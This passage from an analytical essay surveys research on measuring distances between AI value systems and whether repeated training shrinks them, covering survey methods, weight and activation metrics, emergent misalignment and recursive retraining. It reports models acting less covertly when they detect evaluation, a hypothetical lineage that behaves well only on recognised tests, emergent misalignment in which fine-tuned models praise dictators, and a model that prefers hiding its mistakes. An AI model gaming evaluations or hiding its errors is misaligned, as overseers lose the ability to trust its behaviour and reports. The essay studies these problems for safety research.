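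Experiments have found a milder version of this effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three language models on them using five methods. When the models directly answered questions covered in training, all five methods amplified the imbalance, so a model trained on a modest majority of one group's answers gave that group's answers more often than they appeared in its training data. Asking the models to reason before answering mostly removed the amplification, although they still leaned towards the larger group.

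In the same experiments, models passed their preferences on to smaller models, even when the training examples contained no explicit questions about opinions. If the smaller models' training differed only in these examples, the data-processing inequality implies that the larger models' answers to ordinary tasks must have differed, though an evaluator who compared only a few of those answers might not have found a difference.

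Liu and his co-authors also came close to running the test for contraction that the citizens' assembly experiment lacked. They started with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each of them again. When the new data was roughly balanced, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, brought all 11 to an even balance, greatly reducing the behavioural distance between them. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, left most of them close to where they had started when the data was balanced. In both cases the training data determined where an even balance lay, so this convergence doesn't show that models would correct their own errors.

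### Placing models among countries

Some researchers compare models with people by giving both the same survey. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, to 106 language models. They asked each question under each of 625 invented backgrounds that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and social rank, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They then scored the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence.

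Each model or country becomes a cloud of points in a ten-dimensional space. Zhang and his co-authors approximate the clouds with bell-shaped distributions and use a version of Wasserstein distance called W₂. For two such distributions in one dimension, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

The ten-dimensional formula also has one term for the distance between the centres and one for the difference in spread and shape. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their nearest country. About 92% of the squared gap came from the distance between the centres, so the models differed from people mainly in their average answers.

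This is the most direct attempt so far to put the distance between value systems on a human scale, but the scale depends on several choices. The people answered an ordinary survey as themselves, while the models answered against hundreds of backgrounds, many of them stressful. Zhang and colleagues found that these backgrounds systematically change the models' scores, so they may account for some of the gap. The spread of a country's cloud also reflects differences between people, while a model's reflects differences between prompts.

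The ten coordinates are also questionable. They rely on labels from five language models for which survey questions measure which values. All five classified saying that friends are important as a sign of both stimulation (a desire for excitement and novelty) and conformity, which is an odd reading of a question about friendship.

The paper also reports that later generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families form tighter clusters than earlier ones. This doesn't support a contraction argument, because a tighter cluster means that one model's answers vary less from prompt to prompt, not that successive models are getting closer to one another or to people. The evidence is also mostly visual. It comes from plots made with UMAP, which flattens many dimensions into two by trying to keep near neighbours together and can distort distances. In the same flattened space, the paper's own measure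 of spread rises from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. The distance from the human centre shows no steady trend. It is 5.3 for GPT-4o, 3.9 for GPT-5, 6.7 for GPT-5.1 and 4.8 for GPT-5.2.

### Answers that change with the format

The results of surveying a language model also depend on how the evaluator asks the questions. Khan and two co-authors gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

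They also repeated the part of *Utility Engineering* in which GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. With a four-point scale that had no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. So an evaluator could report either that GPT-4o is some distance from a system that values all lives equally or that the distance is zero, depending on whether the scale has four points or five.

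In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts for four families of models and measured how often each model gave its own most common answer. For questions about values and opinions, the average was 0.89 to 0.93 when they reworded the instructions, used near-synonyms or made spelling mistakes, 0.74 when they changed the layout, and 0.33 when they changed the order of the options. Reordering also reduced the average to 0.49 for questions with a correct answer, so much of the instability seems to come from how models handle lists of options rather than from their values.

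Using one format throughout would stop these shifts from obscuring the difference between two generations. But the resulting contraction factor might hold only for that format.

Even if a model's individual answers are unstable, their distribution can be stable, just as we can measure how often a die lands on six without being able to predict a single roll. Zhang and his co-authors make this argument for treating a model as a cloud of points rather than a single point, and other studies support it. *Measuring the Machine* asked each survey question in 6 to 20 wordings, pooled the answers into one distribution and got more stable and replicable results. Results also vary less on some tasks than on others. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores from a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, compared with about 2% for tasks in which models made decisions in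 described scenarios. Khan and the other two authors accept that values may be stable in particular circumstances, and they don't claim that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid.

Instability doesn't rule out measurement, but pooling answers across different orderings of the options can hide differences between systems. Suppose each question has two options, and one system always picks the first one listed while another flips a coin. If the evaluator asks every question with the options in both orders and pools the answers, both systems choose each option half the time, so the distance between them is zero. Within either order, the total variation distance is 0.5.

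Pooling also takes many samples. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, needed about 100 samples to get a stable estimate of the squared difference between a model's average answers and a population's, and several hundred for a stable KL divergence. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used between one and ten.

Even with enough samples, the measures can disagree about which way a model has moved. Libovický compared Llama 3's answers with those of Americans, first using the model's most likely answer and then sampling from its answers. Sampling reduced the squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. If the two sets of answers had come from successive generations of a model, the squared difference would have shown convergence towards American values, while the KL divergence would have shown movement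 away from them.

Both measures also treat each question separately, so they can miss correlations between a system's answers, just as choices between pairs of outcomes couldn't distinguish some mixtures of rankings. If one system always gives the same answer to two questions and another always gives opposite answers, both may still answer yes to each question half the time.

Libovický found signs of this in real models. When he had the language model Mistral explain its reasoning and sampled its answers, its squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about as small as the differences between Western countries. But the correlations between its answers to different questions differed from the American pattern by 1.62, while no two countries he compared differed by more than 0.95. He and Zhang's team used questions from the same survey, yet a model falls well within the range of countries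 by one measure while most models fall outside it by another.

### Behaviour outside the test

Even a large survey covers only situations that resemble survey questions. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), three language models played about 1,200 characters based on real survey respondents and discussed topics such as the retirement age. More than half of the characters failed from the outset to express their assigned values, and only 2% to 7% drifted substantially in later conversations. An evaluator who measured only the change from one conversation to the next would have found a small distance and missed most of the error.

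Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed they were being evaluated. Suppose each generation learns to behave well in any situation it recognises as a test and otherwise acts as its predecessor did. The distance to good behaviour would shrink towards zero on every test, however many samples the evaluator took, and stay the same everywhere else. To detect this, evaluators would need situations that the models can't distinguish from ordinary use, and these may become harder to build as models improve.

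Two systems that behave alike may also respond differently to further training, as in the earlier example with a hidden grading bias. Liu and colleagues compared models that leaned Republican at the end of a two-stage training process. Some already leaned that way after the first stage, while others were neutral at that point. An instruction meant to override their preferences flipped 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. An intervention that changed the models' weights flipped 20% and 36%. Training history may explain the difference, but the groups were broad, so the models that changed less may simply have leaned more strongly Republican.

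## Distances in weights and internal activations

Two systems can behave alike on every test and still differ inside, so an evaluator might want to compare their internals directly. A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing an input. Developers can read both exactly, which avoids the noise of sampling answers, but the distance between two systems' weights or activations may have little to do with what the systems value.

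### Different weights, same function

The obvious distance between two sets of weights is the Euclidean (L2) distance. It fails because a network's hidden units, which do its intermediate calculations, have no natural order. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the weights without changing any output. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), a paper on merging networks, puts the number of equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units at about 10³⁴⁹⁸.

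A tiny network shows what this does to a contraction argument. It takes a number x and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the two results by their outgoing weights and adds them. With incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the output is always x. Swapping the units changes all four weights to their negatives and leaves the output at x, but the two sets of weights are 4 apart. Now let a lineage start with the swapped weights and move halfway to the original ones in each generation:

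| Generation | Distance to target weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | x |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25x |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.56x |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.77x |

This is a perfect contraction in weight distance, with factor 0.5, but the behaviour starts out correct, becomes useless after one generation and then slowly recovers. Real networks have the same problem. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that mixing the weights of two separately trained models usually produces a much less accurate model.

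Ainsworth and colleagues reorder the units of one network to match the other before comparing or mixing the two. This let them blend two separately trained image classifiers in any proportion with no loss of performance. The smallest Euclidean distance over all orderings satisfies the triangle inequality, so it could serve in a contraction argument. But finding the best ordering is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers, and a search that stops early overestimates the distance. This problem mostly doesn't arise when developers fine-tune a successor from its predecessor's weights, because the units keep their order.

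Rescaling is harder to deal with. In networks whose units replace negative values with zero, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing any output. Measuring the distance between the nearest rescaled versions of two networks doesn't solve the problem. A network with one hidden unit and weights (1, 1) outputs x for positive x, and one with weights (1, 2) outputs 2x. Their rescaled versions (100, 0.01) and (100, 0.02) are 0.01 apart, and a larger scale brings them as close as we like. The distance between nearest versions is therefore zero, even though the second network always outputs double what the first does. Measuring between the nearest members of two classes of reward functions failed in the same way.

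### Small changes, large effects

The rescaled networks also show that a tiny change in weights can double an output. A less artificial example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

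Later experiments tested how small a change in the weights is enough to cause misalignment. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a training method that restricts how each matrix of weights can change. Ordinary training can change all 25 million entries of a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix independently, but a rank-1 update is the product of one column and one row, so 10,000 numbers determine it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used both methods to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the insecure code. After rank-1 training, 10.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and it was about 0.3% after ordinary training.

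Their explanation is that a tightly restricted update can't add a separate skill for writing insecure code, so training strengthens the model's existing general disposition to misbehave. The pattern isn't universal, since it didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and full training on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers.

To test whether full training had moved the weights too far, Drake and Eberstadt penalised the squared Euclidean distance from the starting weights. The strongest penalty reduced insecure coding from 9.9% to 0%, but general misalignment stayed at about 1% or less throughout. The result, based on only one training run per setting, does not support the idea that the length of the update determines how much a model's values change.

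Which weights an update changes matters more than the size of the update. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared updates of similar size and found that changing a random selection of weights barely affected a model's predictions, while changing a well-chosen selection affected them greatly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights before training reduces emergent misalignment, even when the researchers identified those weights using a different harmful topic.

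Correction experiments also need to control for response length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, which would suggest a very small contraction factor, but most of that effect came from a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

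### The Fisher metric

The Fisher metric improves on Euclidean distance by measuring a change in the weights according to how much it changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. If θ stands for the weights and δ for a small change to them, the squared Fisher length of δ is δᵀF(θ)δ, where

F(θ) = E[∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ].

p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y to input x, and ∇ log p(y|x) is the vector of rates at which log p(y|x) changes with each weight. E is the average over a chosen set of inputs and the model's outputs to them. The squared Fisher length of a small weight change is about twice the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the change. F works like the matrix M in contraction analysis, except that it can give some nonzero weight changes zero length, so Fisher and Euclidean lengths are not bilipschitz equivalent.

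In the network with one hidden unit and weights (w, v), suppose the input is always 1 and the output is wv plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A small change (dw, dv) in the weights then has a Fisher length of |v·dw + w·dv|. At (100, 0.01), raising v by 0.01 has a length of 1, while raising w by the same amount has a length of 0.0001. Rescaled copies are also at Fisher distance zero, because we can move from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) while keeping wv at 1.

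The Fisher metric only partly solves the problem with ordering. A given training step has the same Fisher length however we order the units. But the distance between two networks that are far apart is the length of the shortest path between them, and every path from the two-unit network to its swapped copy goes through networks with different outputs. The distance is therefore positive even though the two networks always give the same output. An evaluator would still have to match up the units before measuring it.

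Several other problems remain:

- Like an average behavioural distance, the metric gives rare prompts almost no weight.
- A change in wording may be longer than a change from refusing a dangerous request to granting it, because the metric takes account of probabilities and not of consequences.
- For a model with 32 billion weights, F has about 10²¹ entries, so in practice researchers have to approximate it.

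### What a teacher passes on

F also appears in the mathematics of how one model learns from another. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers told the teacher that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes picked up the obsession.

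Cloud and colleagues found that this generally worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change δ. If the student takes one small training step on the teacher's outputs, its weights move on average by about ηFδ, where η is the step size and F is the Fisher matrix for the prompts that produced the data. Its movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to δᵀFδ, which is never negative, so this step doesn't move the student away from the teacher, even if the data is only numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. If the student starts from different weights, the calculation no longer applies, and imitating the same numbers could move it in a direction unrelated to the trait.

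Two students may give the same answers on every test but respond differently to the same training data because only one shares the teacher's starting weights. A behavioural distance would miss this difference, as it would the hidden grading bias in the earlier example. Weights therefore contain information about the next generation that current behaviour may not reveal.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the low-rank training method. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's. These traits transfer together at first and become more distinct as training continues.

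Often, though, a new generation has a different architecture. A model with 32 billion weights and one with 100 billion are points in spaces of different dimensions, so we can't subtract one from the other to get a distance. *Git Re-Basin* likewise assumes that the networks it compares have equivalent architectures. Padding the smaller network with extra units whose outputs have no effect doesn't solve the problem, because the incoming weights of those units could be anything, and so could the distance. Setting those weights to zero would fix the distance only by convention, and padding can't turn one type of layer into another. When the architecture changes, the transmission map takes a model out of the space on which the distance is defined, so even proofs of contraction in parameter space apply only to sequences of models that share an architecture.

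### Angles between activations

Activations are closer to behaviour than weights are, and researchers can often tell what some activation patterns represent. The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, or vector, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. To compare two directions, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The angle depends on which inner product is used, meaning the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The usual rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

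*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that a model's outputs do not determine which inner product to use. At its last step, a language model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word, and the probability of word y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it can't favour one version over another. But the angles between vectors can change. If A stretches the first coordinate tenfold, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98.

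The same stretch can reverse a claim about convergence. Suppose two lineages represent honesty by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in one generation, and by (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) in the next. The distance between the two directions, measured as 1 minus their cosine, falls from 1 to 0.02 before the stretch but rises from 0.02 to 1 after it.

(The quantity 1 minus the cosine isn't a metric either. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short gaps are 0.29 each and the long one is 1, which breaks the triangle inequality. The angle itself doesn't have this fault.)

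Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is French or English and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They estimate this inner product from the model's vectors for all the words in its vocabulary. Their principle is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) agrees that the usual inner product has no special status, but derives a different replacement, under which the basic elements of a representation all have the same length. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the idea that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

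The choice of inner product makes a large difference in real models. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions associated with misalignment in different models. The cosine between the directions for a base model and its instruction-tuned version was 0.80 with the usual inner product and 0.31 with one like Park's. The cosine between the directions for a model trained on bad financial advice and one trained on reckless sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04, so the two models' faults look fairly similar under the usual inner product and almost unrelated under the other.

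### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to track a single trait, such as being evil. They average a model's activations over responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. To find out whether training has strengthened the trait, researchers measure how far the model's average activations have moved in the direction of the resulting vector.

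Movement along a particular direction can be much more informative than the total distance moved. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full training on insecure code shifted the activations by about 154 units, and rank-1 training shifted them by only 88. Yet the rank-1 model was the misaligned one. Its activations had moved 15 units in the misalignment direction, while the fully trained model's had moved 16 units in the opposite direction.

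Measuring the distance between two models by movement along a persona vector gives only a pseudometric, because it ignores every other direction, and misalignment may lie in one of those. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares misalignment directions extracted from versions of the same model trained on different data. For the model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. An evaluator who tracked only one of these directions could therefore see no movement while a model became misaligned along another.

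Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment roughly doubled, from 24% to 50%. They think the training process overcompensated for the push. Nadaf instead removed a small group of such directions during training. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. A model's measured position along a persona vector is clearly connected to its behaviour, but a process that reduces that measurement may not reduce the misalignment.

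Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues also measured how far 822 test prompts were from the planned training data in the original model's activations. After training, prompts closer to the data tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This method measures distance between situations, not value systems, but it could help evaluators decide where to look for the side effects of a training step.

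### How training on one value changes others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of distances between values inside language models, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They wanted to predict, before training, how teaching a model one value would affect its others. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work, using neutral political terms and respecting a user's choice after voicing concerns.

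They trained four base models, two Olmo and two Qwen, on 49 of these values, one value at a time. They did this once with direct preference optimisation, using 4,000 pairs of responses per value, and once with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples. They then tested every resulting model on all 66 values using 11,188 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values.

Their score for each pair of values is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. If a model acted on value v₂ in a share a of the relevant scenarios before it trained on value v₁, and in a share a′ afterwards, the effect of v₁ on v₂ is

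G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

The researchers then tried several ways of representing each value as a vector, and checked whether pairs of values with higher cosine similarity also had stronger effects on each other. The rank correlation was only 0.05 when the vectors came from written descriptions of the values, so two values can sound alike but have little effect on each other in training. The best methods based on activations, which include persona vectors, raised the correlation to about 0.45. This is real progress, but the correlation is still moderate, and a developer who relied on it to predict side effects would often be wrong.

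No distance could reach a correlation of 1 with the effects of training, because a distance is the same in both directions and those effects are not. For example, training a model to give honest feedback might close 50% of the gap in how well it admits uncertainty, while training it to admit uncertainty closes only 10% of the gap in honest feedback. A symmetric measure has to predict the same effect for both. Liu, Bhatia and their co-authors tested how much this matters by correlating each table of effects with a symmetrised version of itself, and got about 0.89 on average. The effects are therefore mostly symmetric, and asymmetry explains only a small part of why the activation methods reached just 0.45.

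The study also suggests a way to compare models with different architectures. Their vectors may have no coordinates in common, but each model has a 66-by-66 table of cosines between values, and we can compare the tables. Across the eight combinations of base model and training method, the tables had an average rank correlation of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.75. The researchers cautiously call this initial evidence that different models share a space of values.

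However, two models with the same table can have very different priorities. The table records how a model relates the values to one another, not how strongly it favours each one, so an honest model and a deceitful one may both represent honesty as close to admitting uncertainty. The study compares single values and does not measure the distance between two agents' whole value systems.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values and measured the coherence of each set as the average cosine between its values. They then inserted a message that went against those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models with more closely related values were more likely to do so, with a rank correlation of 0.43. This is some evidence that closely related values resist disturbance, although the experiment covers a single conversation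 and not a new generation of models.

The 66 values also exclude the ones that would matter most in a catastrophe, such as not posing an existential threat to humanity. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues left these out because the methods need examples of the opposite behaviour, which the models tended to refuse to write.

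## Which distances shrink in studies of repeated training

Several studies show, by proof or measurement, that some quantity shrinks when models repeatedly train on data that earlier models helped produce. They come closest to the mathematics of a contraction argument, but none of them uses a distance between value systems.

### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data that their successors learn from. For example, when a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, it charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains a new model on the repayments that follow, and the new model changes the next set of repayments.

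Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The transmission map T takes θ to the parameters that fit D(θ) best. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖T(θ) − T(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance. The other three letters stand for conditions on the data and the loss:

- ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. The Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
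- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a large γ means a sharply defined best fit.

If εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's theorem applies, and retraining converges to a single model that is the best fit to the data it produces. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold.

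Even when retraining converges, the result may not be the best model. In one of Perdomo's examples, retraining turns a single parameter θ into μ + εθ, where μ is the effect that would exist without feedback. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the contraction factor is 0.2 and the lineage converges to θ = 0.25. But the model with the smallest error on the data it produces has θ = 0.33. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme example, where the only fixed point is the worst model available. In that example, when εβ/γ is between 0.5 and 1, retraining is a contraction and every lineage converges to that model.

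The bound also depends on the units of the parameters. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that rescaling them changes the constants by different amounts, because β covers changes in both the parameters and the data. Suppose ε is 0.5, γ is 1, and the limits on the slope are 4 for changes in the parameters and 1 for changes in the data. Then β is 4 and the bound is 2, which is too large to show contraction. If we multiply every parameter by 4, ε falls to 0.125, γ to 0.0625 and both limits to 0.25, so the bound becomes 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the process, so its true contraction factor is at most 0.5 in the original units too.

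Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, later replaced the distance between models' parameters with a distance between their predictions, so two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are at distance zero. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) also uses a distance between predictions, and proves convergence for models that train on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

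These theorems are about accurate prediction, not values, but they describe a version of Dai's worry. If AI systems influence what their overseers endorse, and each successor is trained on what the overseers then endorse, the successive systems could converge to values that suit the overseers they have shaped.

### Keeping real data in the mix

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, consider a model that generates data such as images. Each generation trains on a fixed set of real data plus λ times as much data from its predecessor. With unlimited samples, and starting close enough to the parameters that fit the real data best, the distance to those parameters eventually shrinks by a factor of about

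c/(1 − c), where c = λ(1 + Lw/α),

or less, provided that c is below 0.5. Here w is the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the output of the best-fitting model, α measures how sharply the fit peaks at the best parameters, and L limits how much the curvature of the fit varies from one data point to another. If the best model matches the real data perfectly, w is 0 and the factor is λ/(1 − λ). One generated example for every four real ones gives a factor of 1/3, and two for every five gives 2/3.

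Unlike the earlier theorem, this result needs conditions on the loss only near the best fit, not everywhere, and its fixed point is the model that fits the real data best. If the real data consisted of human examples of good behaviour, the lineage would converge to the best available imitation of them. With finite samples, each generation adds some error, so the lineage settles in a region around the fixed point, much as in the earlier bound e/(1 − k).

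However, all the correction comes from the real data. With no generated data, λ is 0 and the lineage reaches the best fit in one generation. The contraction weakens as the predecessor contributes more of the training data. A contraction argument about AI values requires the correction to come from the predecessors instead.

Without any real data, the variety of the model's outputs shrinks instead. Bertrand and colleagues consider a normal distribution that each generation refits to samples from the last, and prove that its expected standard deviation falls geometrically towards zero. With ten samples per generation, it is multiplied by about 0.973 each time, so after 100 generations it is about 6% of the original. This is an example of model collapse, the deterioration of models that train on their own outputs.

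In their experiments with image generators, they compared generated images with real ones rather than measuring the distance in the theorem. Their measures included precision, which reflects how realistic the images are, and recall, which reflects how much of the real variety they cover. For one type of generator, precision fell over repeated retraining while recall rose, so the models moved away from the real data by one measure and towards it by the other.

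Later work relaxed the requirement for a fixed proportion of real data. According to Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, several studies found that errors stay bounded if developers keep the original data and keep adding generated data to it, even as the real share falls towards zero. But a bounded error need not shrink, so these results rule out collapse without showing a contraction.

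### Models that reward their own answers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated training in which each generation of a language model learns from its predecessor's scores, with no feedback from people or outside models. The current model writes pairs of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. Training then produces a successor that favours high-scoring answers but stays close to its predecessor.

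The quantity that contracts is the policy condition number,

κ = the average over prompts of 1/π(y*),

where π(y*) is the probability that the model gives to its own most likely answer y*. A model that is certain of every answer has κ = 1, and one that spreads its probability almost evenly over M answers has a κ of about M. If κ is large, a single round of training may leave the model giving its favourite answer a probability of no more than half. Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of the initial κ shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. They assume that the family of models contains the ideal successor, that the model's confidence in its favourite answer never falls below some positive minimum, and that this answer always keeps a minimum lead over the runner-up.

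So the theorem is about how sure a model is, not whether its favourite answer is a good one. In the simplest version of the ideal update, the successor's probabilities are the squares of its predecessor's, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose two models choose between reporting a mistake and hiding it:

| Round | First model reports | Second model reports | κ of each model | Total variation distance |
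|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 1.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 1.04 | 0.92 |

Both models approach κ = 1, so their initial lack of confidence soon stops mattering. But their behaviour becomes almost as different as it can be, because each model's initial preference determines where it ends up.

Fu and his co-authors cite experiments in which this kind of training improved performance on reasoning tasks, which makes sense if a model's most likely answer is usually correct. But if a model slightly prefers to hide its mistakes, the same training strengthens that preference.

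### Eight models and two text encoders

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight language models on one another's writing. The models have 1 to 3 billion parameters and come from six organisations. In each generation, every model continues short prompts taken from human text. Liu and Han pool 2,100 of these continuations and train every model on all of them, starting each time from that model's original weights, so only text passes from one generation to the next. In the basic version, all eight models contribute equally to the pool for five generations. They ran this version twice, with different random draws.

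To compare the models, Liu and Han ran 800 texts per model through a text encoder and averaged the resulting vectors. The distance between two models is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their averages, reported in thousandths. The spread is the average distance over all 28 pairs of models, and the drift is the average distance between each model and its starting point.

They did this with two encoders. One is a version of DeBERTa-v3 trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. The other, all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet for short), learned to place sentences with similar meanings close together. On the same texts from the first run, they gave these results:

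| | DeBERTa | mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at the start | 7.7 | 100.6 |
| Spread after five generations | 8.4 | 21.2 |
| Average factor per generation | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Drift after five generations | 83.0 | 290.5 |

The second run was similar, with the spread going from 7.2 to 8.9 under DeBERTa and from 99.2 to 22.6 under mpnet. So a researcher using only mpnet would report rapid convergence, while one using only DeBERTa would report none. Under both encoders, the models moved far from where they started, and in much the same direction. The average cosine between one model's drift and that of the other seven was 0.97 under DeBERTa and 0.89 under mpnet.

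The factor of 0.73 is an average over five generations and 28 pairs, so it isn't a contraction factor in the strict sense. It also depends on measuring distance as 1 minus the cosine, which for unit vectors is half the squared Euclidean distance. Taking square roots to get a metric raises the factor to about 0.86.

The spread can also change direction between the first and last generations. Measured with DeBERTa, the spread in the first run fell from 7.7 to 4.6 in one generation, a factor of 0.60. It then rose to 10.0 and reached 11.2 before falling to 8.4. Someone who stopped after one generation would have reported faster convergence than the average measured with mpnet.

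### What the models had in common

The models changed in style rather than in values. Common function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words over five generations. The texts lost articles and pronouns, and late passages often turned into chains of loosely related words.

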